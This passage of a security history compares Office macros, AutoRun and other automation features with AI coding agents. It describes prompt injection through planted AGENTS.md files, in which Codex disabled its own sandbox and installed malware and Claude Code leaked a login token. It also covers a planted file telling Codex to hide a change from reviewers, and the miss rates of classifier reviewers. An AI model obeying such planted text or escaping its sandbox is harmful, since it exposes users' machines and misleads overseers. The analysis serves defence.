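Microsoft may have applied the lessons of macros and AutoRun to its agent settings from the start, and the dates mostly support this interpretation. In May 2025, six months before connectors entered public preview, Microsoft's David Weston said that agents' access to them would be off by default, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Microsoft kept that promise. It also added the consent prompt for personal folders within weeks of the first preview, and it made the containers generally available before Copilot Actions.

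In 2024, Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default despite the long history of desktop automation exploits. This is the main evidence against the view that this history explains why its agent features ship switched off. The anger over Recall may have done as much as the older exploits to make the company careful with agents, but the two explanations are hard to separate because both would lead to the same default settings.

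Alternatively, "off by default" may be an early stage of a launch, and competition may push agents into the standard product. Windows Latest argues that Microsoft can't risk stepping back while Apple and Google add AI to their systems. WinFuture's *Windows-Chef* (2026) reported in September that Windows chief Pavan Davuluri still wanted Windows to serve agents as well as people.

The scope of the features has grown. Microsoft put a new text-editing feature behind the Copilot app's existing switch for Copilot Actions, so turning on one turned on both. In October 2026, Microsoft announced that Copilot would be able to use information from the PC and act on the user's behalf, with permission, according to *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*. Microsoft plans to let Copilot move files and change system settings on newer PCs in the coming months, Nová reports in *Copilot toho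 zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory*. The 2026 Windows update also shows how easily a default can change, since it turned on features that Microsoft had previously held back on company computers.

None of these changes turned on an agent for people who had not chosen one. In March 2026, Windows Central reported that Microsoft had dropped plans to put Copilot into notifications and the Settings app after users complained of bloat, and that AI features in Windows would be optional. So far, the record supports the prediction that agents will be able to do more, but not the prediction that Microsoft will turn them on for everyone. But the record covers only a year, and Office disabled unsigned macros by default for about seven years before Microsoft relaxed the rule in 2007.

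Competition could also weaken the protection, even if the default stays the same. Users who find Copilot Actions too limited can install another company's agent and run it in their own sessions, where the Windows setting has no effect.

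## Coding agents and personal assistants that obey files they find

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which write, test and run programs. They work in the user's session, whereas Microsoft gave Copilot Actions a separate account. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, but a command that runs outside one can do whatever the user can. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its settings. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) acknowledged that giving Claude Code so much access was risky, especially with prompt injection, and introduced two features based on sandboxing to reduce the risk.

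### Instruction files

An agent has to learn how each project works, such as which command runs the tests. To avoid explaining this in every session, developers put it in an instruction file, a text file that the agent reads when it starts and treats as directions. Codex, Cursor and several other coding agents share a format called AGENTS.md. One of OpenAI's sample files contains instructions for Codex to run the tests after changing any JavaScript and to ask before adding software that the finished product will depend on.

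According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads AGENTS.md files before doing any work. It begins with the user's personal file, then works down from the project's top folder to the folder where the user started Codex. If it can't find a project, it checks only the current folder, which could be Downloads.

Claude Code looks for its own format, CLAUDE.md, in the current folder and every folder above it. Since September 2026, it has also read AGENTS.md if it finds no CLAUDE.md in those folders (Cornelißen, 2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*). A planted file in Downloads can therefore also affect a session in one of its subfolders, even if the user has a personal CLAUDE.md.

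Anthropic says Claude treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". The text goes into the model's context window with the user's request, and the model may or may not follow it. Both agents find the files by name and location, so they treat a stranger's file the same way as the user's own.

The main check comes when a user first starts the agent in a folder. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts the folder, and Codex ignores a project's configuration files until the project is trusted, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* found that the default answer was yes in four coding agents, including Claude Code, so pressing Enter once started any tools that the folder's settings defined.

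A user who trusts a folder also trusts any file added to it later. Those files usually come from her or her colleagues in a project folder, but from the web in Downloads.

### The file in Downloads

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software that monitors AI agents, reported an attack that took advantage of this. Its report, *Markdown Is the New Executable*, relies on data from the company's own customers. Cornelißen points out that the report is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

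Forever's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a known malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Two of the company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The 13 KB file was written for Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the request to install the package near the end. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) explains that the file presented the installation as setting up tools before the user's task.

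Forever says it blocked the installation before any code ran. It is unclear how much harm the package would have done. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the malware campaign behind it targets Windows, yet the file's installation command used launchctl, a program that comes with Macs.

Nobody knows how the file reached the folder. Forever suspects a website and demonstrated how one could put it there:

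1. The user visits a malicious page, which starts a download. The page chooses the file's name and contents.
2. The browser saves the file in Downloads. When the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they showed a notification. Brave asked first.
3. The user later starts a coding agent in Downloads, perhaps to tidy the folder or work on something she has just downloaded.
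4. The agent reads AGENTS.md and follows it.

If the page had saved a program, the operating system would have required the user's approval before running it. AGENTS.md doesn't trigger this check because it is plain text, which is harmless until an agent acts on it. A label such as the Mark of the Web helps only if the software that opens the file checks for it.

The closest precedent for a planted AGENTS.md is AutoRun on USB drives, which also depended on a text file with a fixed name. But AGENTS.md has no effect until someone starts an agent in the right folder.

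Forever plays down this last condition. Its summary for managers says, "Nobody has to click anything or make a mistake for this to work", but starting an agent in Downloads is a mistake. It may be a common one, since Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent there, and *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* mentions more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions. But the customers are companies, so one employee may be enough to put a company in that half. Companies that pay to monitor agents also probably use them more than most companies do.

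### What happened in the laboratory

Most of the published detail comes from tests that Forever ran afterwards, not from the customer's computer:

| | Customer's computer | Codex test | Claude Code test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the file | Unknown attacker | The same attacker | Forever's researchers |
| File | AGENTS.md | AGENTS.md | CLAUDE.md |
| Purpose | Install function-color | Install function-color, usually replaced by a harmless program | Send Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server |
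| Result | Forever blocked it | Worked in over 90% of attempts | Changed the setting in about 50% of attempts |

Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. The researchers opened Codex in Downloads and gave it an ordinary task. Codex first changed its own settings to add a new tool, and the command that started the tool installed the package. In most runs the researchers replaced the package with a program that opened the calculator. They ran the real package only once, inside an isolated virtual machine.

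The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, in any project. The Concept virus persisted in a similar way in 1995 by copying itself into Word's global template.

Codex's sandbox blocked network access, so Codex started a second copy of itself with an option that turned off the sandbox and approval prompts. According to David, the attacker's file contained instructions to do this, but Cornelißen quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote the option itself. Either way, the sandbox failed because a program inside it could start another program outside it.

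The file's length and dull tone seem to have helped. Markovic reports that Codex refused when the file was just a short request to install a package.

Weizman and Samet found Claude Code much harder to fool, so they wrote a different kind of file. In it, they requested a small settings change that would send Claude Code's requests to a new address, which they described as a company's internal gateway. Once Claude Code made the change, it sent its requests to the researchers' server, along with the token that kept the user logged in. The researchers then used the token to access Anthropic's service as that user. They also got code to run in the same session in about a fifth of attempts.

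Claude Code normally asks the user to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones. We can't tell from the 50% figure how many failures were due to the approval request and how many to refusals. We also can't compare it directly with the 90% for Codex, because the two files had different aims. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) adds that nobody found the Claude Code file on a customer's computer.

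### Is there nothing to patch?

Forever says there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is doing what its developers intended. It compares the agent to a browser that displays a phishing page. Microsoft had made a similar argument about AutoRun, which it called a feature and not a vulnerability.

*An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, although both advise users to start agents in the project's folder. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* had found no public response from either company by 2 November.

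Forever is right that no one made a programming error, but the developers could still change the defaults. Microsoft had not found a bug in AutoRun when it stopped the feature from starting programs on USB drives. Claude Code already makes an exception for the home folder. When someone starts it directly there, her decision to trust the folder lasts only for that session, according to Anthropic. Anthropic could do the same for Downloads or have Claude Code ignore instruction files there. Either change would inconvenience few people, since Downloads is an odd place to keep a software project. OpenAI could also prevent Codex from editing its own machine-wide settings without approval, which would have interrupted the attack even after the agent had read the file.

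The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had released three patches in six months for related attacks through configuration files. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes a flaw that let a project folder run an attacker's program if the folder arrived in a ZIP file or on a USB stick. Claude Code and Cursor had patches by the time the researchers published their findings, but Codex was still vulnerable, and a second version of the attack still worked on Claude Code.

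However, an attacker who can't use an instruction file can put the same request somewhere else. The attack described by The Hacker News used a README, the introductory text file found in nearly every project. The README recommended running a security checker that was really the attacker's program. When the user asked for a security test, the agent ran the program without a warning. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes how researchers at Tenet planted fake bug reports containing a command. Agents at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' test code during a trial that ended on 17 June 2026. Agents have to read project notes and bug reports to be useful, so developers can't simply exclude this text.

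Only the Downloads route was previously undocumented, although Forever also says that the industry had not documented this kind of attack at all. Prompt Security had shown that the code editor VS Code automatically gives AGENTS.md to its AI assistant, and that a harmless-looking file could make an agent email internal data to an outsider. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) dates that work to December 2025. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a compromised code library that wrote its own AGENTS.md. The file directed Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers.

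These were demonstrations, so finding a planted file on a customer's computer is more serious. Malicious project files don't always need an AI model, though. Google Cloud describes one, disguised as part of a coding test, that a code editor reads when the user opens the folder. Antivirus programs missed it for several days, and analysts linked it to an attacker they were already tracking.

### OpenClaw and its add-ons

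OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it became very popular in January 2026. It ran the owner's commands directly on the computer, with the owner's permissions, unless the owner turned on a sandbox.

OpenClaw also had a control server, which was meant to accept connections only from the same computer. Some owners exposed it to the internet to use it from elsewhere. On 31 January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 reachable installations. Many still required a token, so a stranger could have controlled fewer than that.

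A version released on 30 January fixed a flaw that let attackers use a malicious link to steal this token and take over the assistant, even if the server was not reachable from the internet. It also removed the option to run the server without a password or token.

The add-ons, called skills, were a separate problem. A skill is a set of written instructions for the assistant, sometimes with scripts, and almost anyone could publish one on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. In early February, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, nearly all from a single campaign. Many included instructions for the owner to install a prerequisite that was actually malware. On Macs, the malware was often Atomic Stealer, which criminals also spread through ClickFix.

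ClawHub responded by letting users report skills and hiding those with several reports. On 7 February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files for malware, would check every skill. Scanning is good at finding known malicious programs, but a skill can also do harm through ordinary sentences, which are harder to recognise as an attack.

On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, and stayed there for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that it came from Anthropic's verified account and that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. Cursor said that at most 5,000 users were affected.

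The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, sent the attacker details of the computer and tried to set up remote access, which usually failed because it needed administrator rights. An Anthropic employee said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload the file, and that Anthropic's systems were not compromised. The extension was an ordinary program, so the attack didn't depend on how a model responded. Cursor removed the extension quickly, but updating to a clean version did not undo the changes the malicious version had already made.

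### AutoJack and HalluSquatting

In June 2026, Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack on agents built with its AutoGen framework. If an agent visited a malicious web page, the page could run code on the computer. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites*, reports that the attack combined three minor flaws, which Microsoft fixed. Unlike the Downloads attack, AutoJack depended on conventional bugs, so it was clear what to patch.

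HalluSquatting, reported the following month, exploits the fact that language models can invent plausible names for things that don't exist. An attacker finds a name that models often make up, registers it and puts malicious code there. When an agent later produces the same name, it may download and run the code. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that researchers found nine popular AI platforms susceptible and warned that attackers could use the method to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

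Coding agents can also find the names of unregistered packages in files they read, as well as invent them. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 of the sites, files provided for AI systems to read mentioned packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names, added code that would contact their server, and received the first response within an hour.

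## How long each fix took and why

For the older features that vendors have finished restricting, the time from first public abuse to a safe default for most existing users ranged from under a year to more than 27 years. For those they haven't finished restricting, the time is counted up to early December 2026.

| Feature | Shipped | First public abuse | First protective change | Unsafe behaviour off by default | Delay |
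|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | 1989 | August 1995 | Word 97: warning | January 2023: Office blocks macros in files from the internet | 27 years 5 months |
| ActiveX in web pages | 1996 | 1999 | 1999: kill bit for one control | From 2006: Internet Explorer 7 disables most installed controls | About 7 years |
| Outlook's programming interface | 1997 | March 1999 | July 1999: attachment warning | About 2004: Outlook hides risky attachments and limits other programs | About 5 years |
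| AutoRun on USB drives | 1995 | By May 2007 | May 2008: working off switch | February 2011: Windows ignores programs named on USB drives | At least 3 years 9 months |
| Dynamic Data Exchange in Word | 1980s | 2017 | December 2017 | December 2017: Word stops making the requests | Under a year |
| VBScript files | 1998 | May 2000 | June 2000: Outlook hides them | Due about 2027 | Unfinished: 26 years 7 months |
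| JavaScript in Adobe Reader | Before 2009 | February 2009 | 2009: blocklist | No date | Unfinished: almost 18 years |
| OpenClaw skills | November 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026: malware scanning | No date | Unfinished: 10 months |
| Agent instruction files in Downloads | 2025 | October 2026 | None known | No date | Unfinished: 6 weeks |
| Copilot reading hidden text in Word | 2023 | None known; demonstration in 2026 | April 2026: redesigned editing feature | No date | Not started |

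Some of these dates are uncertain. O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Macro Viruses* dates the first Office macro virus to December 1994, when McNamara wrote his demonstration, but Concept was the first to spread among the public. For AutoRun, The Register's *Eighties throwback worm spreads via memory sticks* described the SillyFD-AA worm on 8 May 2007, five months before Brown reported USB worms, and there may have been earlier ones.

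The Outlook date is an estimate. *Reinforcing Dialog-Based Security* (Carlisle and Studer, 2001) reports that many people had not installed the June 2000 update because it made sharing files harder. Outlook blocked attachments by default only from Outlook 2002, according to Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook*. In *Hardcore Software* (2022), Sinofsky recalls that about a third of customers used each of the three latest releases of Office. If Outlook followed this pattern, most users had the protection only once Outlook 2003 was also in wide use, about five years after Melissa.

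The average delay for completed fixes would be too low, because it would leave out VBScript and JavaScript in Reader, which are still unfinished and have already taken longer than everything except macros. Including the agent cases would lower the average further, but only because they are recent.

Vendors and their critics have given five main reasons for the long delays: customers depended on the features, vendors considered the exploited behaviour intended, the harm fell on other people, nobody had good infection figures, and existing computers didn't get the fix automatically.

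### Customers who depended on the feature

Most of these changes disrupted something people relied on. Companies had built internal websites on ActiveX, hardware makers used AutoRun to install their software, and businesses still activate Windows with a VBScript file. In 2022, Microsoft withdrew its macro block for about two weeks because of complaints.

Features with fewer legitimate users were easier to restrict. Microsoft turned off Dynamic Data Exchange in Word the same year attackers began using it. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would also disable Excel's old macro language, which VBA had long since replaced, and it did so soon afterward, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default*.

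Outlook doesn't fit. Microsoft (2000) said that customers and partners had created "thousands of custom solutions" for it, and the company restricted it anyway.

Customers' dependence on macros also doesn't explain the last six years of the delay in blocking them, from 2016 to 2022. Microsoft's optional policy of 2016 blocked macros only in files from the internet, so they still ran in most workbooks that employees made and kept inside their own company. The 2022 default used much the same rule, so Microsoft already had a way in 2016 to exempt many of the people who needed macros. Some customers didn't want macros at all. Sinofsky remembers IT departments disabling Visual Basic in Office because they feared that staff would misuse it or need help with it.

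### Abuse as intended behaviour

Microsoft called AutoRun a feature, Dynamic Data Exchange a normal function and the Concept macro virus a prank. It defended scripting in Outlook as something customers had requested. These views could explain why Microsoft was slow to restrict AutoRun and macros, but it soon changed its mind about Dynamic Data Exchange and Outlook.

JavaScript in Adobe Reader is another exception. Adobe accepted that attackers were exploiting bugs and patched them one at a time, but it has left JavaScript on by default for almost 18 years. Vendors can fix a problem quickly when they call it a bug, without reconsidering the default setting.

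Whether a fix was labeled a security update had a clearer effect on how it reached people. For example, Microsoft labeled its AutoRun update "non-security" and was slow to send it out automatically.

### Anderson's argument about who pays

Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that poor security often results from bad incentives. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove her wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there grew careless. American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Anderson concluded that problems are likely when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer if it fails.

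He then applied economics to software. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, because they can exchange files and other companies write add-ons for it. The first copy may cost millions to produce, while further copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have invested in a program find it expensive to switch. These conditions tend to leave one dominant firm, so vendors have to grow quickly.

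To grow, a vendor needs outside developers to write software that works with its product. Strict security makes their job harder, so the vendor leaves it out and lets users deal with the resulting problems. Anderson thought it was often rational to follow what people called the Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version ...". Anderson later wrote in *Security Economics* (2012) that Microsoft had to please developers at least as much as users to beat the Mac and the rival operating system OS/2.

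Buyers don't correct this if they can't tell which product is safer. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half the used cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers initially offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell for that, so the price falls to $1,000. A software company that gives up features for security has the same difficulty getting buyers to pay for the added security.

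Users may also spend too little on protecting each other. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that someone might spend $100 to protect her own computer but not even $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon. Email worms posed a similar problem, because the person who opened the attachment exposed everyone in her address book.

Anderson's argument explains well why Microsoft shipped Word, Outlook and Windows with so few restrictions. It may also help explain why the fixes took so long, although he didn't discuss macros. A company with hundreds of Word macros would have to rewrite them to switch word processors. If a fix broke those macros, it would annoy the customer and remove a reason to stay with Word.

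The argument is less useful for explaining why some delays were longer than others, since users bore most of the harm in every case. Outlook is a partial exception because ILOVEYOU also disrupted Microsoft's own email, but Melissa had done that a year earlier and led only to a warning. PowerShell's strict defaults in 2006 are compatible with the argument, because by then Microsoft dominated the desktop and had less need to win over developers.

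### Missing infection figures

AutoRun is the best case for this explanation, because Microsoft could not tell how many infections it caused. In *Deeper insight into the security advisory 967940 update*, Shostack (2011) thought good data were probably impossible to get. Microsoft was still influenced by the figures it had. Christopher attributed the stricter default in Windows 7 to a marked increase in AutoRun abuse since the start of 2009.

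Macros don't fit this pattern well. The macro virus Concept topped a prevalence table in 1996, and Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* (2016) says that macro malware infections were still increasing. Microsoft responded with an optional policy to block macros in Office 2016 and extended it to Office 2013 that October, according to *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016). It did not change the default for another six years.

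ActiveX doesn't fit either. Internet Explorer 7 disabled most installed controls without anyone first showing that each one was dangerous.

### Changes that didn't reach existing computers

In the 1990s, many people got a safer default only when they bought a new version. This lengthened the delay for Outlook and left Word 97 users without the stricter macro rule in Office 2000. It also left Internet Explorer 6 users exposed in 2009.

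Microsoft could already deliver AutoRun changes automatically, however. It had sent out the repaired off switch that way two years before it sent the new default. The 2022 rollout of the macro fix took nine months from the first preview to the slowest business channel, a small part of the 27 years the fix took. VBScript is still on by default even though Windows has had automatic updates for many years.

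Customers' dependence on the old behavior explains more of these cases than any other reason, but it mainly explains why vendors hesitated. It doesn't show that they had to wait as long as they did, since Microsoft often had a workable compromise years before it changed the default.

### The Trustworthy Computing memo

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees by email that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces the memo. Gates wrote that Microsoft had made its products attractive by adding features and making them "richly extensible", which is close to Anderson's account. He wrote that from then on, when employees had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security".

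The memo followed two worms, Code Red and Nimda, that attacked Microsoft's software in 2001 and led some customers to reconsider using its web server. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard recalls working on a small team that helped developers secure their products but could not keep up with demand. In December 2001 he spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of his book on writing secure code, which Gates had read by the following Monday.

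Microsoft trained its developers and reviewed its code for flaws. In 2003 it began releasing security patches monthly, and in 2008 it published the security process its developers followed. Automation features also became safer. Windows XP Service Pack 2 made it easier to ignore requests to install ActiveX controls, Internet Explorer 7 disabled most installed controls, and PowerShell blocked script files by default. Bill Gates's 2002 security memo was probably not the only cause of these changes, since worms had already given Microsoft a commercial reason to improve.

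Gates didn't mention macros, AutoRun or ActiveX. He praised the Outlook changes of 2000 as "a good example" of putting security first. The Register mocked this praise because it thought Microsoft had made the changes only after years of public humiliation. Gates also wanted customers to get security fixes automatically, but for years Microsoft didn't deliver the AutoRun change that way because it didn't consider the change a security fix.

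That same month, Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack, who later explained the AutoRun update for Microsoft, proposed ways to judge whether the company meant it. Several of the recommendations in Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) concerned automation features:

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Store macros separately from documents | Office documents can still contain macros |
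| Eliminate ActiveX controls marked "safe for scripting" | Microsoft kept the mark but disabled most installed controls in 2006 |
| Leave features that most people don't need uninstalled | Windows still installs VBScript and turns it on |
| Rely on sandboxes instead of signatures | Office added a sandbox for viewing files in 2010 but still trusts signed macros |

The clearest setback came five years after the memo, when Microsoft loosened the macro rule in Office 2007 and again chose convenience over a safer default.

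Attitudes toward the abuse of intended features changed more slowly than coding practices. In Microsoft's anniversary article, Lee Holmes recalls the maxim, popular in 2001, that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker can run a program on it. In 2008 he used similar reasoning to explain why bypassing PowerShell's restrictions was not a bug. By 2022 he welcomed the move away from this "security absolutism" because defenders could still do a lot after an attacker got in.

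### Why Outlook changed in weeks and macros took decades

Microsoft released the Outlook update 35 days after ILOVEYOU, but the 27-year figure for macros counts the time until users had lasting protection, not the time until Microsoft first acted. Office 2000 had already restricted macros, so the question is why Microsoft relaxed the rule in 2007 and then took 15 years to bring back a strict default.

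The fixes took different amounts of time partly because the damage from ILOVEYOU was much easier to see than the damage from the macro downloaders of the 2010s. A downloader's victim might notice nothing until the malware stole her passwords, and by then she had little reason to blame Word.

But Melissa had been highly visible too. Larry Seltzer, a security editor at eWeek, points out that it "wasn't enough" to make Microsoft change Outlook. Sinofsky told Microsoft's interviewer in June 2000 that it was hard to prepare an update before the company knew what attackers would target, but Melissa had revealed the target over a year earlier.

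Both features had many dependent customers, so the number of customers doesn't explain the difference in timing well. Outlook's customers were probably easier to accommodate, because Microsoft could work with Siebel, SAP and other software companies, and it gave administrators a way to exempt their own tools. With macros, anyone who had ever recorded one might depend on it, and Microsoft had no practical way to find all those people.

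Whether a partial fix was available may have had the most effect on how long each full fix took. After Outlook's attachment warning failed against ILOVEYOU, Microsoft could no longer reasonably hope that a warning would be enough. In Office, however, Microsoft kept adding partial protections: the notification bar, Protected View and the 2016 policy. Each gave it a reason to think it could leave the default unchanged.

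The 2016 policy also protected the most influential customers, because large companies could enforce it. Microsoft says such policies aren't available in Microsoft 365 Apps for business, the edition for smaller firms.

Two cases can't show which factor mattered most. ILOVEYOU did more damage than Melissa, so scale alone might explain the stronger response. Even after ILOVEYOU, restricting Outlook was a sensitive subject inside Microsoft. Sinofsky wrote a 20-page memo to his engineers that weekend but never sent it because he thought it would be "too controversial", according to The Register (2020).

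### The features that stayed out of trouble

Seven older features are too few for firm conclusions about delay, and six of them belong to Microsoft. The features also overlap, so a decision about one affected the others. Melissa was both a macro virus and an Outlook worm, and ILOVEYOU needed both VBScript and Outlook.

The cases are in the record because something went wrong, so they can show how vendors responded to abuse but not what proportion of automation features attackers abuse. To estimate that proportion, we would need a list of all automation features, including those nobody wrote about because nothing happened.

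Lotus 1-2-3 is one widely used program that avoided the problem, even though its spreadsheets could contain macros. Experts had discussed macro viruses since the 1980s, and Harold Highland wrote a paper about them in 1989. O'Reilly reports that the antivirus industry was "perplexed" when macro viruses didn't take off in 1-2-3 or the word processor WordPerfect, and suggests that virus writers may have been waiting for the right application. Muttik gives a more specific explanation, that users would have seen a 1-2-3 virus working through the menus. If he was right, a modest limit on what macros could do made them a poor way to spread a virus but left them useful for ordinary work.

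AppleScript had fewer limits until 2018, yet no AppleScript worm reached the scale of ILOVEYOU, probably in part because there were fewer Macs. Password-stealing malware later used AppleScript.

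## Approval prompts, off-by-default settings and source labels for agents

Developers of AI agents have borrowed approval prompts, off-by-default settings and source labels from older desktop software. Agents make all three harder to rely on, because agents ask for permission many times a day, need outside content to be useful and rewrite what they read.

### What approval rates measured in Windows Vista

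Outlook's attachment warning had failed against ILOVEYOU, but Microsoft tried prompts again on a much larger scale with User Account Control in Windows Vista. Most home computers had a single account with full administrator rights, so any program could change the whole system. Vista gave these users two access tokens, an ordinary one for daily work and one with full rights. When a program needed full rights, Windows asked the user to approve on a separate desktop, where other programs could not fake a click.

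Fathi reported in *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's Windows 7 blog, that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts in Vista and 91% after its first service pack. The figures come from customers who volunteered to send Microsoft usage data. They are percentages of prompts, not of people, so users who installed a lot of software influenced them more.

Fathi worried that users were approving prompts out of habit. His better evidence was a lab study in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared. The wording was part of the problem, since 83% could do so with a redesigned prompt.

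The prompts also led software companies to rewrite programs that had unnecessarily required administrator rights, a benefit that didn't depend on users reading the prompts. The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, though Windows itself still caused about 40% of prompts. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, the company chose a default for Windows 7 that no longer prompted people who were changing Windows settings themselves.

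### How often Claude Code users approve

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or the time period for either figure, so the rise may not mean much.

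A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 97%, but so does a user who approves the three dangerous requests and rejects three harmless ones. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and OpenAI counts this as a success. The share of dangerous requests that people approve is a more useful figure, but it is hard to measure in ordinary work because such requests are rare.

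Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

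The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so they might have been more careful at home. But that doesn't readily explain why they got worse during a session, which suggests that repeated prompts do make people less attentive.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. But they may reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different one, so the gap exaggerates how much more vigilant they are when reviewing plans.

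Many users had already stopped approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This approach is reasonable for mistakes that users can see and undo, but stepping in cannot retrieve a private file that has already left the computer.

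### Automatic reviewers and their errors

Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing most of Claude Code's prompts with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews risky actions. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As Anthropic described it in March, auto mode works as follows:

1. Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without a review.
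2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model, called a classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read.
3. The classifier makes a quick first check that errs towards blocking. If this raises an alarm, it reasons about the action at more length before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

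Planted text can't directly influence the classifier, because it is not part of the classifier's input. A separate check scans the text the agent reads and adds a warning if it looks like an attack.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review rejected seven of the other 720. Codex found another way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

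The measured error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Anthropic's experiment with paid testers | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Anthropic's tests on 52 real cases of overstepping and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Anthropic's 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not reported |
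| Auto mode | Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks | 81% | 31.9% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Auto-review | OpenAI's artificial cases of overstepping, and real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto-review | OpenAI's artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | Not reported |

The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. A request to clean up old files, for example, may not say which ones. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. An agent that couldn't delete something with a command sometimes got the same result by editing a file. Ji and colleagues don't think their figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary work contains fewer tasks with unclear scope.

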